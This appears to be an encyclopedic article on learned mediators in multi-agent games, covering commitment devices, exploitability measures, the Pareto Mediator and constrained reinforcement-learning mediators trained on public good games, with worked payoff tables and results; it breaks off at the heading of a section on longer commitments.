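# Learned Mediators and Their Exploitation by the Agents They Guide

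## What a mediator is and how one is learned

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that helps self-interested agents reach an outcome they all prefer to the one they would reach by themselves. Depending on its powers, it acts for the agents that agree to it, recommends actions to them, or pays them when certain outcomes occur, but it cannot compel anyone. Economists and computer scientists have studied mediators since the 1970s, mostly by working out on paper what the mediator should do in a game whose rules and payoffs are completely known. A learned mediator, a more recent idea, is a computer program, typically a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on many rounds of play. Training leaves errors in that behaviour, and if training continues while the agents play, the behaviour keeps changing. Self-interested agents can profit from both the errors and the changes.

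### The prisoner's dilemma with a third action

In game theory, a game consists of some agents, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how well the agent does, in money, time or whatever else it cares about. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the agent that picks the row, and the second to the agent that picks the column.

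| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| Cooperate | −5, 7 | 2, 2 |

If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 7 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 5 either way. An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. Defecting is a dominant action here because it is the best response to whatever the other agent does. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its action alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each agent 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. A promise to cooperate does not help because it does not change the payoffs.

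Now add a third action, "commit". An agent that commits lets the mediator choose its move. The mediator follows a rule that both agents know in advance: if both have committed, it cooperates for both, and if only one has committed, it defects for that one. The set of agents that have committed is the coalition. The larger game is the same for both agents, so it is enough to list what one of them gets from each of its three actions:

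| An agent's own action | if the other defects | if the other cooperates | if the other commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Commit | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing yields the same as defecting against a defector (0) and against an agent that cooperates without committing (7). Against an agent that has committed, committing yields 2 and defecting yields 0. Committing therefore never does worse than defecting and in one case does better, so two agents that see this will both commit and get 2 each. The mediator leaves the payoffs of the original game unchanged but makes each agent's cooperation conditional on the other's, which the agents could not do by themselves because they move at the same time. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* applies the same rule to a dilemma in which mutual cooperation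 gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 1, and two agents that commit get 4 each.

Committing is attractive because the mediator defects on behalf of an agent that commits alone. If it cooperated for that agent instead, the other agent would get 7 by defecting and only 2 by committing too, so joint commitment would not last. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the larger game, because an agent that faces a defector gets 0 whether it commits or defects. Agents that reason about the game can work out that joint commitment gives both a higher payoff, but agents that learn by trial and error have to stumble on it first. Ivanov and colleagues remark that this takes some coordination, possibly by luck.

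### The general definition

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) developed a theory of this device. In its definition, as Ivanov and colleagues restate it, a mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send to it and, for every possible coalition, a joint strategy that it plays for the members. The joint strategy may be random and may coordinate the members' moves. An agent that sends no message plays for itself. A mediator is called minimal if each agent has only one available message, which amounts to "act for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, when all payoffs are common knowledge, a minimal mediator can bring about every outcome that a mediator with more messages can.

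Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, describe a mediator as a conditional contract that each agent may sign or not. But Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) point out in *Mediators in position auctions* that in the older literature on conditional contracts, the joint plan takes effect only if every agent accepts it. A mediator also plays for the agents that accepted when others did not, and all of its deterrent force comes from this.

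A mediated equilibrium is an equilibrium in which everyone commits. More exactly, in the wording of Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, it is a mediator for which unanimous delegation is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game: no single agent gains by taking its move back while the rest leave theirs with the mediator. (The "strong" in Monderer and Tennenholtz's title refers to a harder requirement, that no group of agents gains by leaving together.)

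Davis and colleagues show how much a mediator can help with an example in which each of *n* agents owns a computing job and wants to minimize its delay. A slow machine takes slightly more than 1 unit of time whatever its load. A fast machine takes no time unless all *n* jobs land on it, in which case each job takes 1 unit. The fast machine is better for every agent whatever the others do, so all of them choose it and the total delay is *n*. If everyone delegates to a mediator, it sends one job, picked at random, to the slow machine and the rest to the fast one, which cuts the total delay to slightly more than 1. If one agent withdraws, the mediator sends all the remaining jobs to the fast machine, so the agent that withdrew waits at least 1 unit on either machine. Each agent therefore prefers to delegate and accept a small chance of being sent to the slow machine.

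Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, in which the agents are interchangeable, has a mediated equilibrium that reaches the highest possible total payoff. The result can fail without symmetry. Davis and colleagues found that with two jobs of different sizes, two machines and delays proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can produce about 1.21 times the optimal delay. The mediator can't simply impose the optimum, because it has to keep the agent with the better outside option willing to participate.

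Mediators also differ in what they can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator only needs to see who has committed. The mediators in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) and in Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's work can also condition their moves on the actions of the agents that stayed out. This is hard to arrange in practice, because every agent's move has to pass through something like a router.

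### What agents can do against it

When a mediator acts for agents, their only recourse against it is to refuse to commit. Ivanov and colleagues stress that an agent cannot pretend to commit and then deviate, since it has no move left to make after committing. An agent can still gain by refusing whenever the mediator goes on cooperating with the remaining agents and the one outside benefits from that cooperation.

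Agents with private information can also lie about it. Ashlagi and colleagues work through a game in which player 2 knows which of two payoff tables applies and player 1 does not. Player 1 does best with action *a* under table A and action *b* under table B, while player 2 only wants the two actions to match. The mediator asks player 2 which table applies, then plays (*a*, *a*) for table A or (*b*, *b*) for table B. If player 1 chooses its own action instead of committing to the mediator, the mediator deliberately plays the wrong action for player 2, which holds player 1 to at most 3 instead of 5. Committing and telling the truth is then an equilibrium under either table. The equilibrium is fragile because player 2 earns 2 whichever table it names, so it neither gains nor loses by lying, while a lie would cut player 1's payoff from 5 to 2.

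A weaker kind of mediator can only recommend actions. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets 0, and if both swerve, each gets 6. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability (both swerve, only the first dares, only the second dares) and privately tells each driver its own part. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so obeying yields 7, the highest payoff in the game. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so obeying yields 4 on average and daring yields 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages 5. When obeying is a best response to every recommendation an agent might receive, the result is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert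 Aumann introduced in 1974.

An agent can disobey a recommender. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) models the full range of options under such a "weak" mediator: an agent may stay away from it, misreport its own situation, or listen to the recommendation and then play any function of it. The agent can therefore use the recommendation as information about what the others are about to do. A recommender is useless in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent told to cooperate gains 5 by defecting, whatever the other agent was told. More generally, Davis and colleagues note that no correlated equilibrium gets an agent to use a machine that another machine beats in all circumstances. They also note that an acting mediator can reproduce any correlated equilibrium, but a recommender cannot reproduce everything an acting mediator can achieve.

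The remaining instrument is money. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; journal version 2004) considers an interested party that can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the agents do, and keep its promises. It cannot change the rules, forbid actions or levy fines. In the paper's opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The party wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now dominant for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2. They therefore separate, and the party pays nothing because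 it promised payments only if they shared a provider.

The *k* in the title is the amount that the party actually has to pay out. For a single target outcome *z* in a finite game, the paper gives its smallest value exactly:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z) ]

Here Uᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff, *x* ranges over agent *i*'s actions, and z₋ᵢ means that all the others play their part in *z*. The formula adds up the most that each agent could gain by deviating alone from *z*. This sum is zero exactly when *z* is already a Nash equilibrium, so promises can select among equilibria for free, but inducing any other *z* costs money.

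In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent gains 5 by defecting when the other cooperates. Securing mutual cooperation through payments therefore costs 5 per agent, or 10 in total, although mutual cooperation is worth only 4 more to the pair than mutual defection. The money isn't wasted, since the agents receive it, but someone has to supply it. A mediator that acts on the agents' behalf can get the same cooperation without paying them.

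An agent can turn the payments down and carry on as before. It can take the money and misbehave only if the payer's view is incomplete. Monderer and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that the payer observes the actions and that the agents believe it will pay. They also show that if an agent is supposed to randomise, a payer that sees only the chosen action cannot tell whether the agent did so as agreed, and their basic results no longer apply without an additional device. If agents have private information, they show that implementation at zero cost is impossible in general. A payer in a complicated environment will often reward something it can measure in place of the thing it wants, and the agents can then supply only the measurable part.

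### From one move to many

The games described so far last a single move, but most situations that interest engineers last longer. Ivanov and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles, whose manufacturers can program the cars' rewards but not the passengers'. The usual model for such settings is the Markov game. At each time step, the world is in some state, each agent observes part of it, and all agents act at once. Their actions determine each agent's reward and, together with chance, the next state.

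An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation. The agent tries to maximise its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less because the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a given observation onwards. That expectation depends on every agent's policy, so when one agent changes its behaviour, the value functions of all the others may change.

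Reinforcement learning is the business of finding a good policy by trial and error. In the actor-critic method that Ivanov and colleagues use, each agent has two neural networks. The actor is its policy. The critic is its running estimate V of the value function. After each step the method computes a surprise:

δ = r + γV(next observation) − V(current observation)

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action a little more likely in similar circumstances, or less likely if δ is negative. This adjustment to the actor is a policy gradient step. Training also adjusts the critic to reduce δ², which improves its predictions. Over many episodes, the actor comes to favour actions that earn more reward, given how the other agents currently behave.

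Adding a mediator to this scheme takes few changes. Each agent's actor gets one more action, to commit, and the mediator gets its own actor and critic. The mediator's actor takes as input an agent's observation, the list of agents in the coalition and the index of the agent whose move it is choosing. The mediator's reward is the sum of the coalition members' rewards. A commitment lasts *k* steps, where *k* is the commitment window (unrelated to the *k* of k-implementation). Agents may commit only at every *k*-th step, and the mediator then chooses their moves for *k* steps. Each agent learns only from its own experience and shares no network with the others, so that any cooperation comes from self-interest. The simplest mediator only maximises the coalition's total reward, while a more careful version adds constraints that keep agents willing to join.

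### Why learn it, and what that costs

A person can write down the right mediator for the prisoner's dilemma in one sentence. A mediator for a long game must have the right move for every state and every coalition. Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions, and twenty-five, the largest number that Ivanov and colleagues tried, can form more than 33 million. Deriving a mediator can still be possible in a long game. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) treats games with many moves and hidden information, and computes the best strategy for a recommending mediator subject to the constraint that honest reporting and obedience are a best response for every player. But this computation needs a complete description of the game, including every branch and payoff, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of moves. Often nobody has that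 description, and a designer who can run the environment but cannot write it out has to train the mediator instead.

A derived mediator comes with a proof that covers every deviation of a specified kind, including those nobody has thought of trying. The proof does not cover other deviations. For example, the 2022 algorithm leaves the mediator's strategy undefined once two or more players deviate. Training a mediator relies on estimates instead. The critic approximates the values, and the training procedure replaces each expectation with an average over sampled play. The final policy differs by some amount, called the policy error, from the policy the mediator should have.

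In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator's policy error is small. Ivanov and colleagues first trained two agents without a mediator, and both learned to defect almost always. When they added a mediator trained only to maximise total reward, the agents committed with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.967. The mediator cooperated with probability 0.979 for each of two committed agents (the correct figure is 1) and about 0.01 for a lone committed agent (the correct figure is 0). With the payoffs above, two committed agents can then expect 1.958 each instead of 2, and an agent that defects against a committed one can expect about 0.07 instead of 0, so committing is still by far the best response to a committed agent.

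Yet the argument that made committing dominant no longer holds. It relied on a committed agent getting exactly 0 against a defector, the same as if it had defected itself. Under the trained mediator it gets about −0.05, because once in a hundred times the mediator cooperates with a defector on its behalf. The loss is negligible here, and easy to find because the whole game fits in nine cells. In a game with millions of states, the designer sees only the states that came up in training, while an agent that gains from the mediator's mistakes has a strong incentive to search the others.

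## What counts as exploiting a mediator

A mediator can make mistakes that no agent can profit from. The mediator that Ivanov and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma occasionally cooperates on behalf of a lone committed agent, which it should never do, yet committing is still the best response to a committed partner. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a mediator is. Vulnerability depends on how much an agent can gain, measured against a baseline of the behaviour that the designer wanted.

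### Exploitability

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, call this baseline the agent's direct strategy. If the mediator asks for private information, the direct strategy is to report it truthfully, and if the mediator recommends actions, it is to obey. For a mediator that acts on the agents' behalf, the counterpart is to commit. Agent *i*'s exploitability is then

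eᵢ(μ) = maxₓ uᵢ(μ, x, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ, d)

Here μ is the mediator's policy, uᵢ is agent *i*'s expected payoff, and *x* ranges over every strategy open to agent *i*. The profile *d* has all agents following their direct strategies, and d₋ᵢ is the same profile without agent *i*. The first term is the agent's best-response payoff, and the second is its payoff from the intended behaviour. Both terms hold the mediator and the other agents' behaviour fixed. The result cannot be negative, because *x* may be the direct strategy itself. If it is zero, the agent cannot gain by deviating alone, as with the trained prisoner's dilemma mediator, despite that mediator's policy errors.

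The sum of this figure over all agents is the same expression as Monderer and Tennenholtz's k(z), the price of securing an outcome through payments. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the sum by the number of players, so the average can be small even when one agent is strongly tempted, if many others are not tempted at all. Some guarantees only limit the gain. *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, for instance, proves that no agent can gain more than a small amount, which shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows.

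Zhang and colleagues measured the exploitability of several auctions in which two bidders, each with a budget of 1, bid for two items, one after the other. In a single second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is optimal. This typically isn't true when bidders must spread a budget over two rounds, and the second-price auctions they tested were exploitable, as was the first-price auction. They then computed a better mechanism by setting the mediator against an adversary that searches for profitable deviations. The new mechanism removed the incentive to misreport and raised more revenue than the second-price auctions. It gives an item away for free about 8% of the time, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier.

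The formula takes a maximum over every possible strategy, which can be computed exactly only in fairly small games. In larger ones, researchers train an agent to exploit the policy and report what it earns. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on games where the exact answer was known. The neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the exact figure in two small games, but only 69% against a Texas Hold'em player that always calls. Sampling noise aside, the method can only understate exploitability, so a search that finds no profitable deviation does not prove that none exists. *ApproxED* (2023) also uses learned best responses during training, adjusting strategies to reduce the estimated exploitability, so the training does not address any exploitability that the estimate misses.

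Timbers and colleagues add that the number doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. By that measure, a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn to win.

### What the agent uses, and who pays

An agent can exploit a mediator that does what its designer asked. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a public good game in which three agents can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and a mediator maximises the coalition's total payoff. Once two agents have committed, the mediator contributes for both, and the third gets 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining. If it stays out, the two committed agents get 1/3 each instead of 1. Exploitability is 1/3 even though the policy contains no error, because the fault is in the objective the mediator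 was given.

Closing such a gap can make the mediator less attractive. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), language-model agents vote on the design of a mediator for their trades. Their instructions include a warning that cancelling a trade when only one party has delegated prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator.

Agents can also exploit a policy error, in which the mediator departs from a safe rule that the designer intended. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma mediator cooperated on behalf of lone committed agents much more often than it does. A defector would collect 7 each time, so defecting would beat joint commitment once the error rate passed about 28%. The agent that trusted the mediator would lose 5 each time. If a mediator pays for outcomes, the same sort of error reduces its budget. More training may remove a policy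 error, but a gap in the rule would remain even after perfect training, so fixing it requires a new objective.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that simulated households in a study of learned taxation developed ways of avoiding tax. That could reflect a loophole in the kind of tax the planner was allowed to set or a badly learned schedule of rates. The two can look alike from outside because the public budget loses revenue either way.

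If the mediator is still learning, an agent can also exploit the learning process. The formula above misses this because it holds μ fixed, whereas the agent's current behaviour changes the mediator it will face later. The natural fix is to hold the mediator's learning rule fixed instead and compare the agent's total return over the whole run. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a mediator that starts without knowing what the agents want. It infers their preferences from the outcomes of play and pays them to move towards the outcome it prefers. They prove that the average payment per round falls towards zero, provided that every agent learns by a method with low regret. An agent that pretended to be harder to persuade would violate that assumption and put the mediator's budget at risk. The survey repeats a related warning that models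 of human behaviour built by imitation are not robust to adversaries who expect to be modelled. When a learning mediator has no budget, the other agents bear the loss, because the mediator learns to give them worse terms.

The formula also fails to account for agents cooperating against the mediator, because it lets only one agent deviate at a time. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example of the fast and slow providers, exploitability is zero and the payer expects to spend nothing. But if both agents choose the fast provider, the payer must give agent 1 the full 10 it promised, and agent 1 can compensate agent 2 for the 1 unit it loses. If the mediator makes no payments, the loss falls on agents outside the cooperating group.

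### Refusal, mistakes and sabotage

The formula also gives a positive number in cases where "exploitation" is the wrong word. Ivanov and colleagues modify the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, and they add an action for the second agent, "sacrifice", which leaves it with 0 and the first agent with 5. A mediator that maximises the total payoff will choose "sacrifice" for the second agent whenever both commit. The second agent gets 1 instead of 0 by staying out, and in training it learned to do so, committing only 0.2% of the time.

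The sacrificed agent's exploitability is 1, three times the free rider's, and its departure lowers the first agent's payoff by 4. But it gets no more by leaving than the 1 it would get if the mediator did not exist. None of these papers states a general test for telling exploitation from legitimate refusal, but the following one fits their examples. An agent exploits a mediator if it gains by deviating, if another agent loses as a result, and if the intended behaviour would have left the deviating agent at least as well off as the game without the mediator. The free rider meets all three conditions, since it would get 0 without the mediator and 1 by joining. The sacrificed agent fails the last one, so its departure is a legitimate refusal.

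The requirement that someone else is made worse off matters most when a learned rule rewards what it can measure. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) distinguishes gaming such a rule from improving. A student can look like a stronger applicant by studying more, which makes them one, or by switching schools for a better class ranking, which doesn't. Either way the student gains by responding to the admissions rule, but only switching schools misleads the college.

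Some deviations hurt everyone involved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents still defected about 3% of the time. Each defection against a committed partner lowered the defector's payoff by about 1.9 and the partner's by about 2. These defections are mistakes left over from learning by trial and error. Doing the same thing on purpose would be sabotage, but exploitability would still be zero because the formula includes only the deviator's payoff.

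In a two-player zero-sum game this distinction disappears, since one side's loss is the other's gain, and Timbers and colleagues can define a policy's exploitability by its result against a worst-case opponent. Games with mediators are rarely zero-sum, so a designer worried about sabotage needs a separate measure of how far a deviator can reduce the others' payoffs, whatever happens to its own. Observing a single round is not enough to identify sabotage, since an agent holding out against a learning mediator also accepts losses at first.

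### A hard case: the Pareto Mediator

Exploitation is hardest to define when a mediator asks agents what they would do without it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* proposes such a mediator as an alternative to those that use committed agents to punish the rest, which can harm everyone. Each agent submits an action and states whether it delegates. The mediator works out what every delegating agent would get if all the submitted actions went ahead. It then looks for actions for these agents that maximise their total payoff without giving any of them less than that. Agents that did not delegate play what they submitted, and if fewer than two delegate, the mediator changes nothing. The submitted actions are therefore a fallback and set the minimum payoff for each delegating agent.

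In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Two agents that submit "defect" and delegate are each guaranteed at least 1, so the mediator can cooperate for both. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the payoffs are 0 and 3, and no other outcome gives the defector as much, so the mediator doesn't change their actions. Both agents therefore submit "defect", delegate and get 2. The paper proves that in any two-player game, delegating an action is never worse than playing the same action without delegating. This result doesn't determine which action to submit.

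Defection is what these agents would really have played, so the example involves no pretence. The game of chicken does leave room for it. The paper does not examine bluffing of this kind, and the calculation below is not taken from it. With the payoffs used earlier (6 each if both swerve, 7 and 2 if only one dares, 0 each if both dare), the mediator produces these results for two drivers who delegate:

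| Fallback submitted | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 6, 6 |

Only the outcome when both drivers dare has changed. The floor there is 0 for both, so the mediator can make both swerve. Suppose the first driver would swerve and the second would dare without a mediator, which is an equilibrium of the original game and gives them 2 and 7. If both submit these actions honestly, the mediator cannot improve on them. If the first driver submits "dare" instead, both get 6. By submitting a harsher fallback, the first driver gains 4 and the second loses 1.

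By the test above, this is exploitation through a gap in the rule. The mediator is supposed to leave no delegating agent worse off, but it judges this against the submitted actions, and the bluff has replaced the real alternative with a crash. The example is awkward, though, because total payoff rises from 9 to 12 and the split becomes equal. A driver who honestly submits "swerve" against a bluffer and gets 2 is a clearer victim. The bluff is also risky. If the other driver dares without delegating, the mediator does nothing and both get 0, whereas an honest fallback would have given the bluffer 2.

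In the paper's experiments on small random games, learning agents decided at the same time which action to take and whether to delegate, so they could have learned to bluff. The paper reports average rewards and delegation rates, which do not show whether they did.

The closest later theory is about safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced these as improvements on how representatives would play by default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Each program has a default action, and if the defaults would lead to a bad outcome, two programs that allow renegotiation can switch to a better one. The paper shows that players have no reason to decline an improvement for fear of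 losing bargaining power, provided they are sure nobody will treat a program differently for allowing renegotiation.

Under similar assumptions, each player can also secure at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, however aggressively the other player bargains. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In chicken, that lowest payoff is 2, which is what the honest driver gets against a bluffer. Bluffing would therefore remain just as profitable if the result carried over to the Pareto Mediator.

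An agent might also shape the Pareto Mediator's estimate of what each agent wants. The paper stresses that agents do not report their preferences, so they cannot lie about them directly. In its restaurant experiment, the mediator predicted diners' tastes from their past Yelp ratings and reassigned the reservations of those who delegated. Even when diners' tastes depended mostly on factors the mediator could not observe, total payoff was higher than without a mediator, and much higher than under a planner that forced assignments on everyone, because diners could decline to delegate. That option protects diners from a mediator that misjudges their tastes, but not from another diner who writes reviews to get better tables, which would exploit the learning process.

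## Training a mediator that agents want to join

Agents can decline to join a mediator, which limits what it can do to them, but a mediator achieves nothing if no agent joins. A designer therefore has to train a mediator that finds good moves for the group and that each agent prefers to join. Ivanov and colleagues treat the agents' willingness to join as a constraint on the search for good moves.

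### One network for every coalition

The mediator's actor network takes the coalition as an input, so one network can represent a different policy for every coalition. It chooses each member's action separately. Choosing among combinations of actions instead would mean 1,024 options for ten agents with two actions each, and each additional agent would double that number.

The critic takes the coalition and every agent's observation as input and estimates a value for each agent, committed or not. To estimate what a member would have earned by staying out, the training program gives the critic the same situation with that member removed from the coalition. This requires access to everyone's observations and rewards during training, but not afterwards, when only the actor is used. The critic also learns from the coalitions that form, so it gets few new examples of small ones once nearly all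 agents commit nearly all the time.

Write Vᵢ(C) for the value that agent *i* can expect in the current situation when the coalition is C. The simplest objective, which Ivanov and colleagues call naive, is to maximise the members' total value:

Σⱼ Vⱼ(C), summed over the members *j* of C

After each step, training adds up the critic's prediction errors δ for all the members and makes the mediator's latest moves more likely if the sum is positive. This objective doesn't include what a member could earn by leaving or what an outsider gains from the members' cooperation.

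### Two constraints

The constrained mediator maximises the same total, subject to two conditions for every agent. In the formulas below, C∖i is the coalition C with agent *i* removed, C∪i is C with agent *i* added, and E is an average over coalitions.

Incentive compatibility: E[Vᵢ(C)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(C∖i)], over coalitions that include *i*

Encouragement: E[Vᵢ(C∪i)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(C)], over coalitions that leave *i* out

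Agents inside the coalition should do at least as well as they would outside it, and agents outside should do no better than they would inside. Both comparisons use averages because an agent decides whether to join before it knows who else has committed.

If the agents decide independently, the two lines are the same inequality, since both compare joining with staying out against the same mix of other members. But in training, the incentive-compatibility constraint changes how the mediator plays for agent *i* once *i* has joined, making joining more attractive, whereas the encouragement constraint changes how it plays for the others when *i* is absent, making staying out less attractive.

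A mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what the agents would have done by themselves, because joining then makes no difference. But the constraints are weaker than requiring zero exploitability. The payoff for staying out is based on the agent's current policy, and a better policy might earn more outside the coalition. A constraint that holds on average may also fail for a particular coalition.

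### How training enforces the constraints

To turn the constraints into something a policy gradient can follow, Ivanov and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights that act as prices on broken constraints. When the mediator chooses a move for member *i*, it learns as if its reward were

Σⱼ∈C rⱼ + λᵢrᵢ − Σⱼ∉C νⱼrⱼ

The first term is the coalition's total reward, as before. The weight λᵢ gives extra importance to the member whose move it is, and the weights νⱼ count the rewards of outsiders against the move. Training adjusts λᵢ by the rule

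log λᵢ ← log λᵢ − α[Vᵢ(C) − Vᵢ(C∖i)]

where α is a small step size and the critic supplies both values. If agent *i* would do better outside, the bracket is negative, λᵢ rises, and the mediator starts to favour agent *i*. If joining already pays, λᵢ shrinks. Working with the logarithm keeps the weight positive. A matching rule raises νⱼ whenever agent *j* profits from staying out. This procedure is called dual gradient descent, and it runs alongside the ordinary training of the actors and critics.

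Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator does not punish outsiders, and that members only cooperate less often while an agent stays out. That is true of their games, where withholding cooperation is the worst the mediator can do. But in a game with harsher options, the minus sign in front of the outsiders' rewards would reward the mediator for using them.

In principle, each weight should depend on the state, since an agent may have a good reason to leave in one state but not in another. Ivanov and colleagues used a single constant for each weight. A constant weight can satisfy a constraint on average over a whole game but leave it violated in some states, and an agent that can choose when to commit may stay out in those states.

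### Deriving the 0.75

The public good game shows what the encouragement constraint does. Each of N agents has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the total contribution by *n* and shares the result equally among all N agents, so each agent's payoff is

(n/N) × (number of contributors) − 1 if it contributed, or − 0 if it did not

With three agents and a multiplier of 2, each contributed unit returns 2/3 to every agent, but the contributor gives up 1. Keeping the unit is therefore the dominant strategy, although each agent would gain 1 if all three contributed.

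The naive mediator contributes on behalf of any coalition of two or more agents. This creates the free ride described earlier, since the third agent gets 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining.

Now suppose the mediator contributes with probability *p* for each member when only two agents have committed. The expected number of contributions is 2*p*, so the third agent gets (2/3) × 2*p* = 4*p*/3 by staying out. Joining still yields 1, so staying out is no better than joining when 4*p*/3 ≤ 1, which means *p* ≤ 3/4. The two members get 4*p*/3 − *p* = *p*/3 each, so they want *p* as high as possible, and the best value is 3/4. The members then get 1/4 each instead of 1/3, and the third agent is indifferent between joining and staying out.

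A lower probability would also produce full commitment, and would make the third agent better off joining. But the mediator's objective covers every coalition, including the pair, which pushes *p* up to the point where the third agent is indifferent to joining.

Holding the probability of contributing at 0.75 is difficult. Contributing for one of two members adds 1/3 to the pair's total and 2/3 to the outsider's payoff. Ignoring the term with λᵢ, this changes the mediator's objective by 1/3 − 2ν/3. The mediator would therefore do best to always contribute if the weight ν were fixed below 1/2, and to never contribute if it were fixed above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every probability would do equally well. The policy stays near 0.75 only because ν rises when the third agent profits from staying out and falls when it does not.

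### Three, ten and twenty-five agents

Ivanov and colleagues trained both kinds of mediator on this game, using a multiplier of 2 with three and ten agents and 5 with twenty-five. The table gives averages over ten training runs. A reward of 1 means everyone contributes. The total payoff is proportional to the number of contributors, so the reward is roughly the share of agents that contribute.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
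|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a mediator | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward, naive mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Reward, constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Commitment rate, naive | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| Commitment rate, constrained | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| Rate at which the constrained mediator contributes | 0.959 | 0.858 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator's reward is close to 2/3, the reward when two agents contribute and one free rides. The constrained mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 for a pair and 0.996 for the full group. The probability for a pair is slightly above the derived limit of 0.75, so an agent playing an exact best response would still gain a little by staying out.

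In the larger games, the naive mediator fails differently. With ten agents and a multiplier of 2, contributing benefits a coalition only if it has at least six members. Each agent committed about 16% of the time, so a typical coalition had one or two members. Free riding alone doesn't explain this, since it would leave six agents contributing and four profiting from them. The mediator is right not to contribute for such a small group, but committing then has no effect, so the agents have no reason to learn to do it. The constraints avoid this collapse, probably because they remove the advantage of staying out while coalitions are still forming.

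The averages don't show how much the constrained mediator's cooperation falls when a single agent stays out. Ivanov and colleagues argue that training on every coalition makes the mediator robust to rare defectors, since it has a sensible policy for incomplete groups. But that policy must also deter agents from staying out. If nine out of ten agents have committed, an outsider gets 1.8 when they all contribute and 1 by joining, so the mediator can contribute at most 5/9 of the time without making it better to stay out. One absence, even an accidental one, therefore cuts the other nine agents' cooperation by almost half.

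Accidents are also common in large groups. If ten agents each commit 96.1% of the time independently, all ten commit in only about 67% of rounds. Calculating the deterrent for each smaller coalition in the same way gives an average contribution rate of about 0.85, close to the trained mediator's 0.858. With twenty-five agents that each commit 93.3% of the time, a full coalition forms in only about 18% of rounds. The deterrent is milder there because the larger multiplier lets the mediator contribute 5/6 of the time when one agent is missing.

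The result for twenty-five agents also depends on the agents being interchangeable. This let Ivanov and colleagues give the mediator's critic only the number of coalition members and have the actor produce one policy for all of them. The mediator therefore had to distinguish 25 coalition sizes instead of 33 million coalitions. It is an open question whether the method can learn separate policies for that many coalitions when the agents differ.

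### Longer commitments

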